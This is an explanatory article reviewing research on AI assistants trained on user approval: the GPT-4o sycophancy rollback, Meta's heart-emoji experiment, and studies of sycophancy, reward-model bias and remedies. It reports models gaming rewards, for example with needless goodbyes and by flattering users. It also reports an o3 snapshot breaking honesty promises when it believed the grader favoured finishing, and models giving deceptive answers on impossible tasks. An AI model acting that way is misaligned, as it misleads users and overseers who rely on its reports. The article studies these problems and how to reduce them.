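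University Times' *Tips for improving feedback and mitigating the effects of biases* makes the usual recommendation to combine several kinds of evidence. This helps most when the sources are prone to different errors. Students can report whether feedback was timely and clear to them, but they are badly placed to judge whether a low grade was fair. A colleague who sits in on a lecture can't judge that either, unless she also reads some of the graded essays.

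## What happens when AI assistants are trained on user approval

AI developers can test the effect of user approval more directly than universities can test the effect of student ratings, because a university can't rerun a semester without the ratings. A developer can train several copies of an assistant, weight user approval differently in each, and assign users to them at random. Developers have published few such tests. More of the research measures whether people prefer agreeable answers. That preference doesn't by itself show that training on approval makes assistants agreeable, because developers also reward other things.

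### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

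The update combined several changes that had each looked good in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In some cases the assistant's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

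That diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data. The incident therefore doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from user approval rather than the other changes.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

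The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it partly measured the same kind of thumbs-up that OpenAI had just used in training. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it paid doctors for high patient ratings and then used those ratings to check whether the payments had harmed care.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

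### Training for hearts

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people attach to about one in 1,000 replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the same assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

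| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 2.0% | 4% lower |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 2.8% | 16% lower |

The margin of error puts the 28% between about 19% and 37%. The smaller rise is much less certain and could be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training on hearts made the assistant say goodbye more often, whether or not the conversation was over. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said it several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about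 half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Hearts are rare, so even a large percentage increase adds very few. Per million replies, the version with the highest weight received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and produced about 21,000 more replies containing "bye", roughly 74 for each extra heart.

Meta's results on refusals are more relevant to candor. Its reward model, like a patient survey, sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users seldom leave a heart when an assistant turns them down. Removing unsafe examples from the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, as patient surveys are.

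This is the strongest evidence here that training on users' approval changes how an assistant behaves, because random assignment and nearly identical training leave few other explanations. Han and colleagues found a more cheerful tone, needless goodbyes and lower helpfulness scores from another reward model, but they did not test whether the assistants agreed with false claims more often. The extra hearts came mostly in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want a warmer tone.

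### What Claude's users gave a thumbs-up

Anthropic has studied the ratings that users give its assistant, Claude, in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm that a technical glitch proves someone is spying on the user, declare the user's partner a narcissist, or write a breakup message that the user sends word for word.

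Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Where Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with something the user already thought, and seldom by inventing a falsehood.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

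Ratings were below average, however, when a conversation showed signs that the user had already acted against his own values or adopted a judgment he didn't really hold. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. That makes sense because someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who still believes he is under surveillance thinks Claude helped him discover it.

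These results don't show that agreement caused the high ratings. Few users rate anything, and Anthropic expects those who do to pick conversations that went unusually well or badly. Users also rated whole conversations, and we can't know how the same person would have rated a franker one. Someone who talks to Claude for hours about a divorce may give a high rating because they are grateful for the attention.

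The categories also cover much more than flattery. In one of the paper's test examples, an exhausted user with a report due asks the assistant to decide what to do next. A reply that orders the user to stop and eat counts as a possible distortion, while one that gives much the same advice doesn't, because it leaves the choice to the user. People could reasonably prefer the blunter reply, which is no less candid. The results on beliefs are therefore the most relevant to candor.

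### How people rate a franker assistant

Researchers can assign people to assistants at random to rule out the possibility that certain users seek out certain conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants by varying the instructions they gave to one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one assistant to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. They told another to be supportive and criticize only gently, and a third to agree even when the user was factually wrong. The default assistant got no such instructions.

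The researchers first tested the assistants on factual questions, repeatedly pressing each one to accept a wrong answer.

| Assistant | Correct after pressure | Correct on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Gently agreeable | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Always agreeable | 8.7% | 53.6% |

The last column comes from a different, harder set of questions, asked without pressure from a user. All four assistants did about equally well on these, so the instructions evidently affected how readily they changed their answers under pressure, but not their ability to answer correctly.

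Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the assistants and rated it on a five-point scale. The accuracy-first assistant averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the always agreeable one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. A developer choosing between the accuracy-first assistant and the default on these ratings would have released the default.

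The two flattering assistants did not get significantly better ratings than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest that this is partly because the default was already so agreeable. When a user stated an opinion and then asked the assistant to choose between two positions, the default picked the user's side 72 to 80% of the time, depending on the test (a neutral assistant would do so half the time). Training on approval may make an assistant more agreeable only up to the point where more flattery no longer improves its ratings.

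But the accuracy-first assistant may have scored lower because of its manner. The instructions changed both tone and accuracy, so the researchers can't separate their effects. A doctor's manner mattered a great deal to the German parents of premature babies, so a warm assistant that held its position just as firmly might have scored much higher.

The participants also had little chance to reward accuracy. The researchers measured it on factual questions, but participants gave their ratings after discussing policies on which there is no agreed right answer, so they never had to choose between a pleasant mistake and an unwelcome fact. The accuracy-first assistant left people less sure of themselves in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the default, which is good only if they had been too sure before.

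In a separate study, 198 people used the same assistants to improve two emails they had written, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbors. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups, so frank feedback brought no measurable benefit, though the task may have been too easy to show one.

An assistant's agreement can do more harm when the user is in a personal quarrel. Naveed and Fain cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which a flattering assistant made people more confident that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. People still tended to trust and prefer the flattering answers. Some of the harm falls on the friend or partner in the conflict, who never sees the conversation and can't rate it.

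### Does training pass the preference on?

Naveed and Fain changed the assistants' instructions, not their training, so their results show what users like but not what training on users' ratings would do. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing training by using a reward model to choose among replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into distorting a user's beliefs, judgments or actions, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and kept the reply that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. If the reward model favored distorting replies, as users' thumbs-up ratings seemed to, choosing from more replies should have led to more distortion.

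The share of distorting replies hardly rose or fell. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and those other aims may have offset a preference for agreement. The result is only partly reassuring, because the reward model didn't discourage such replies either. The program that classified the replies also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and this unreliability could have hidden a modest effect.

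Some sycophancy appears before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages: base models, which only continue text; models after training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning); and models after preference training.

The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions and put pressure on them in two ways. One was to add a remark such as "I think the answer is B", which shifted even the base models towards B. They shifted more if the remark came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong, which is a sensible way to treat evidence.

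The researchers applied the other kind of pressure after the model had answered correctly, by having the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training changed its answer more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared answers with equal confidence. The finished assistants changed their lowest-confidence answers more than half the time.

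This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models, Tülu 3, and increased it in another, OLMo 2. However, Yao and colleagues cite work by Blank and colleagues that found models' tendency to give in grew mainly during preference training. Shapira and colleagues also found that one model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

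Preference training could still be an indirect cause of what Yao and colleagues found. OpenAI says the example answers it uses for supervised fine-tuning come from people or existing models. If developers of open models also train on answers from assistants that learned to please raters, a new model could learn to do the same by imitation. Yao and colleagues did not test this.

It does explain why simple counts of changed answers can mislead. A model switches to the answer a user suggests only if

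ln(probability of its own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer) ≤ push,

where the push is how far the user's remark moves the model towards the suggestion. Suppose a remark makes the suggested answer seven times as likely relative to the model's own, a push of about 1.9. A model that considered its own answer four times as likely as the suggested one will switch. A model that considered its own answer 50 times as likely won't, though the remark moved both equally.

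Further training made all the models in the study more confident, so in a single exchange many of them changed their answers less often than their base models did. The same confidence makes it harder for a user to correct a model when it is wrong, so changing answers less often doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists flattery.

These experiments mostly used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that answered with a single letter. Larger assistants that reason before they answer may behave differently.

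### Learning what the grader wants

Training may teach a model not only to agree but, more broadly, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in o3, an OpenAI model. They used snapshots from a long run of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

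Doing a job well and earning a good grade usually require the same behavior, so it is hard to tell which goal a model is pursuing. To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of each model snapshot and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task with an incentive to break an explicit promise of honesty in order to finish.

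| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. This difference changed how often they broke the promise by 16 percentage points early in the run and by 78 points late in the run. The late snapshot had broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change was that it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in a set of coding tests, on things like punctuation, while its choices between other parties changed much less.

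The finding concerns graders in general, not user approval specifically. The researchers warn that the same model may behave differently in ordinary chat than in tasks that resemble its training. No study cited here has shown that an assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings learns to think about what will earn them. If it did, it would be like Prendergast's worker who has heard the boss's estimate before giving his own. It might also give honest answers only to users who seemed to want them.

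### Insistent patients

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models in the role of an emergency doctor across 1,425 simulated visits. Another model played a patient who wanted something medical guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a migraine-like headache, an antibiotic for viral sinusitis, or an opioid for recent back pain. The patient never accepted a refusal and kept asking for ten exchanges. The doctor models' instructions included the relevant guideline and a request to be helpful and empathetic.

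The models agreed to the CT scan in 44.0% of visits, the antibiotic in 37.9% and the opioid in 27.2%. The researchers suspect the models are more careful about opioids because the dangers are better known, while the harm from an unnecessary scan is slow and hard to see. OpenAI's GPT-5 never prescribed the opioid or the antibiotic but ordered the scan in 52% of the visits where the patient wanted one. Whether patients pleaded, argued or cited studies made little difference.

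Human doctors also give in to patients. When actors posing as patients made unannounced visits to resident physicians in California, the residents ordered low-value tests about a quarter of the time, though the actors were less persistent than the simulated patients.

Results varied far more between models than between requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok-3-mini never gave in during 75 visits each, while Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time. Scoring error is unlikely to explain this difference, because two physicians who read 95 of the conversations agreed almost completely with the automated judges about which models had given in.

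Peng and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may be partly responsible, but they didn't compare models with and without it or collect satisfaction scores from the simulated patients. Two models never gave in, so an assistant can withstand this kind of pressure, but the study didn't test whether real patients would rate such an assistant well afterwards.

The researchers ran these visits in October 2025, so the rates don't describe the newest models. Newer models in the study didn't always do better. GPT-5-mini gave in at 46.7% of visits, compared with 9.3% for the older GPT-4.1-nano. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that sycophancy had been declining across generations of Claude but had not disappeared. In Naveed and Fain's later tests, GPT-5.4-mini with its default behavior still ended up with the wrong answer on about 40% of factual questions after a user pressed it.

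## Which lessons carry over to AI assistants, and where the comparison fails

Research on assistants trained on user approval is only a few years old, so people who worry about it often argue from doctors and teachers. The argument has three premises:

- People can't judge the substance of the advice they rate.
- They give higher ratings to advice that agrees with them.
- Whoever receives the ratings adapts to them.

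If all three are true, ratings will make advice less candid. For doctors and teachers, adaptation has the weakest evidence. Patients do rate doctors lower for some refusals, but few studies show that scores change what doctors say. For AI assistants, adaptation is the easiest of the three to establish.

### How well the argument fits assistants

Users notice many faults in chatbots' answers. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), most negative feedback in these conversations comes after an answer that failed to satisfy the user. But users can also be satisfied with a false answer. For example, someone who is wrongly told that a mole looks harmless may be pleased with that answer for years.

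The evidence that people reward agreement is fairly strong. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic assistant's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less sycophantic one. They also trusted its competence and integrity more, much as the cancer patients in Houston put more trust in the doctor who was vague about their prospects.

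Reward models have a similar bias, but its strength varies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models on questions where each one scored the correct answer highest. They then added user suggestions, some right and some wrong.

| Reward model | Favored the user's wrong answer | Favored the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
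| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The four newer models at least favored right suggestions more often than wrong ones, so they did not reward agreement regardless of accuracy. The three Skywork models had the same training but started from different language models, which apparently affected their scores considerably.

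Meta's experiment with heart emojis showed that putting more weight on predicted approval changed how its assistant wrote. No hospital study discussed here provides such direct evidence of adaptation.

### Why training is stronger than a bonus

A doctor can decide that her patient's health is worth more than a small part of her pay. A model has no similar choice during training, because the reward changes the model itself, and the effect of even a small reward can add up over many rounds. Distortion is therefore more likely in assistants than in doctors.

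Training may be safer in one respect, though. Harvard's instructors seem to have inflated grades partly because they overestimated how much strict grading would hurt their ratings. Ordinary training responds to actual rewards, so an assistant shouldn't become agreeable because it overestimates how much candor would hurt its ratings. There may be exceptions, since later versions of OpenAI's o3 changed their behavior after training on invented documents about what their grader would reward.

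Professionals also have reasons to be candid that don't depend on ratings. A doctor who isn't candid can lose her license, face a lawsuit, embarrass herself in front of colleagues or feel ashamed. A model has only its other training and the rules its developer gives it. These safeguards can be enough, as with the two models that never gave in to simulated patients. But a hospital that starts paying for high ratings can't change what a medical board punishes, while an AI company controls both the safeguards and how much weight training gives to user approval. It can weaken the safeguards while adjusting that weight, as OpenAI thinks it did with GPT-4o.

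Chatbot users can rate an answer within seconds, before acting on any of it. Hospital patients receive the HCAHPS survey at least two days after going home, which gives them a little time to find out whether the advice worked. One remedy is to delay the feedback. *RLHS* (2025) found that people regretted fewer purchases when their shopping assistant had been trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account, rather than on immediate ratings.

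AI developers' main advantage is that they can run randomized tests that hospitals can't, as Meta did. But these tests are useful only if they measure something besides approval, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o.

### Ratings that may express no preference

Chance affects an assistant's ratings much less than a doctor's, because one model serves millions of people. A clinician with 50 survey responses and a top-box score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. An assistant with a million ratings and the same approval rate has a standard error of 0.04 points. If agreeing with people raised approval by one point, the effect would be lost in the chance variation of the clinician's score but would be 25 times the assistant's standard error, so a bias too small for a doctor to notice could still influence training.

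Averaging ratings removes only the errors that vary randomly between raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings express no real preference and that the resulting errors don't cancel out. They searched two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in about 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

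Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as changes of opinion. One person saw an assistant answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the top harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request worded differently.

The researchers looked more closely at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They judged that 25 involved no real preference and that in 14 the rater had made up an opinion on the spot. Most of the others looked like misreadings. The researchers picked these cases for their contradictions, so the shares don't show how common empty ratings are overall. They think people often do have real preferences when one answer is plainly better than another.

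The errors also leaned in one direction, which is more worrying for training. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. A developer who collected more ratings from the same kinds of people would reduce the random error but keep the bias.

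The rating scale may explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 can't contradict himself by 15 points, and someone who clicks at random will average about 50, which is too low for a dangerous request. Inconsistent raters may therefore be careless rather than tolerant of harm, though their ratings would distort the average either way. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these raters would produce a better reward model. They studied quality and harm ratings, and did not test whether empty ratings favor agreement with the user.

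### Dropping a signal or giving it less weight

Medicare dropped its survey questions about pain, but nobody seems to have isolated the effect on prescribing. The equivalent in AI training is to stop rewarding a particular kind of user approval. OpenAI withdrew the whole GPT-4o update, not just the thumbs-up signal. A few months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't explain how.

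Meta's experiment is more informative, because the version trained without hearts had the fewest needless goodbyes. But removing users' hearts or thumbs-up ratings can't fix a bias in the rest of the reward. If paid raters also prefer agreement when they compare answers, the main reward model will still learn that preference.

A milder remedy is to keep the ratings but lower the stakes. Toronto Metropolitan University did this when it stopped using student surveys to measure teaching effectiveness in promotion decisions, but there is no good evidence on whether grading changed. In Meta's experiment, cutting the weight on hearts by two thirds removed about two fifths of the extra goodbyes and three quarters of the loss in helpfulness. Lowering the weight helps, but a developer can't assume the side effects will shrink in proportion.

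### Asking what happened

Patients' answers to the CAHPS surveys are more factual because the questions focus on what happened, but cancer patients could still give perfect scores while wrongly expecting to be cured.

In training, the nearest equivalent is a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might include telling the user when to call an ambulance. A second model checks the answer against the rubric, and the assistant receives a reward for the items the answer covers.

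*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports strong gains from this method in medicine and science. Using the same checklist for every question worked less well because it missed what particular questions required. Universities that use the same form for every course may have a similar problem, since "explained the material clearly" means something different in a laboratory than in a seminar.

Rubrics can fail if the judge applies them carelessly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which the judging model gives a high score for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. The rubrics in the earlier study also relied on reference answers, so mistakes in those answers could carry over into training. Neither result directly shows that rubrics reduce sycophancy, but they should help if the criteria include the unwelcome fact and the judge checks that the answer states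 it.

### Correcting for leniency

Greenwald and Gillmore wanted universities to correct student ratings statistically for lenient grading. Arena, a website where the public votes on which of two AI answers is better, makes a similar correction for length and formatting. When it introduced the correction, smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini fell in its rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Arena has since added corrections for emojis and positive tone. These corrections change the rankings, but they don't change any assistant unless its developer also uses them in training.

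Fein and colleagues tried correcting the reward models themselves. For length, they compared a model's internal activity on long and short versions of the same correct answer, and took the average difference as the direction that represents length. They removed that direction before the model calculated its score. The same method worked for several other biases, including a bias against answers that admit doubt. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", and the correction made this drop smaller.

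The method failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement when they were right, or causing some other loss. The study also found that corrections can go too far. Several newer reward models that developers had trained not to favor long answers tended to penalize them instead, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Similarly, a university that lowered the ratings of lenient graders too much would punish good teachers whose students had earned their high grades.

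OpenAI corrected for sycophancy more directly in GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, much like the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

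This is good evidence that a developer can reduce sycophancy considerably. But the two models differed in many other ways, and OpenAI measured the result with the same kind of score it had used in training. The remedy was also incomplete, since a later, smaller GPT-5 model still often ended up with a wrong answer when a user pressed it in Naveed and Fain's tests.

### Expert reviewers

Some universities have moved from student ratings towards peer review, which is subject to colleagues' biases. AI developers can ask experts to judge answers that ordinary users can't. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised the company. The experts who rated replies to people in serious distress found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones from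 an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

In OpenAI's automated tests on difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated model's answers were rated acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. That implies almost 90% fewer unacceptable answers, whereas the experts found 39% fewer. The comparison is rough because the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o instead, but the gap is a reason not to rely on automated scores alone.

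Experts also disagree. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared answers in 7,034 medical cases and were unanimous in 55.2% of them. In the rest, they split two to one, so any two physicians agreed in about 70% of cases on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Expert review can correct for what patients don't know, but on many questions the result will depend on which experts the developer hired.

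### Independent checks

In Gujarat, random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together cut false pollution reports by about 80%. Developers can copy the repeat measurements most easily where they already know the correct answer.

When OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model, it set tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. In later tests with an image removed, 9% of the model's responses were deceptive, compared with 87% for the older o3. With broken browsing tools, the figures were 11% and 61%.

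These tests come close to rewarding candor itself, but only in easy cases. Nobody disputes that an image is missing, and the user has no strong belief about it. When an answer is a matter of judgment, developers often have another AI model judge it, and that model may have the same blind spots as the assistant. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model choose between a corrected answer and one that still contained an error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but only 72.2% when it had needed a user's complaint to fix it. A judge trained much like the assistant lacks the independent measurements that the engineers in Gujarat could get from their own instruments.

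Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used a version of it to reduce sycophancy in a small model, SmolLM3-3B. However, rewarding only the predictions worked almost as well. The researchers couldn't explain this, and they ran each version only once.

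### Using ratings to find faults

Jerant and colleagues would use patient surveys only to find doctors who need help. A developer could likewise treat users' complaints as reports of possible faults, and decide separately what the assistant should have said. OpenAI has some reason to keep considering them, since it says that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much complaints help models fix their answers. They planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed cause and effect, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Complaints from real conversations also seemed to help, but that result is weaker. The researchers measured whether a revision addressed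 the complaint, and a model that hasn't seen the complaint can address it only by luck or its own judgment.

Only 47.9% of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Many of the others reflected the user's own taste or circumstances, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on these complaints might give everyone vegan recipes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* also found that training on user feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

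A developer who trusts an AI judge might wrongly conclude that user complaints are useless. Among the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues identified cases where only the revision made with feedback addressed the complaint. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

Complaints are least useful for detecting flattery because, as in Prendergast's model, clients don't report mistakes in their favor. If an assistant praises a user's bad business plan, the user sees no reason to complain, so the developer also needs to check a random sample of the answers that users liked.

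### Better refusals

Teaching doctors to refuse well has had mixed results. In the California trial with actors posing as patients, training did not measurably change how many low-value tests doctors ordered. Training is more likely to change a model's behavior than a doctor's.

OpenAI used to train its models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer method that rewards the most helpful answer that is still safe. If a question about a dangerous chemical could come from a student or a poisoner, the assistant might explain the general principle and leave out the instructions. The training penalizes unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative.

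Models trained this way were safer on such ambiguous requests and much more helpful overall, both in controlled experiments and when OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3. Human evaluators also tended to prefer their answers. This supports defenders of patient surveys, who claim that a good refusal needn't lower approval much. But the method was designed for dangerous requests, and the results don't show whether users would be as content to hear that they are wrong.

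### When resisting pressure goes too far

Low ratings often reflect bad service. A doctor with poor scores may be refusing to prescribe useless drugs, or she may be ignoring her patients. Users likewise give a thumbs-down to programs that crash and answers that miss the question. A developer who treated unpopularity as a sign of candor would reward these failures too. An assistant can also be blunt and confident but wrong.

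Training against sycophancy can also make an assistant stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separated two reasons a model might change its answer. In one test, the model had answered correctly and the user objected without giving evidence. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and then received a note containing evidence for the right answer. A good assistant should keep its answer in the first test and change it in the second.

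The researchers trained four small open models to resist empty objections and tested each on four sets of questions. Resistance improved in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model became worse at correcting its mistakes in response to at least one of two forms of evidence. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting wrong ones also fell, by about 50. Training the models both to resist empty objections and to respond to evidence helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations the model still didn't improve at both.

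Even before this training, the models were less likely to accept evidence that a user presented as his own opinion. On average, the share of their mistakes they corrected was 7 to 15 percentage points lower than when the same text came as a reference note. Some caution about users' claims is sensible, but here the claims were accurate.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found the same problem and a partial solution. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of resisting users, models accepted only 27 to 47% of users' valid corrections. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through the question accepted 65 to 80% and also resisted false suggestions well.

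Counting changed answers alone would not reveal this difference. In the truth-serum experiments, one version never changed its answer under pressure because it gave the same response whatever the user suggested, and the researchers treated it as a failure. Developers therefore need to test both whether an assistant keeps right answers and whether it gives up wrong ones.
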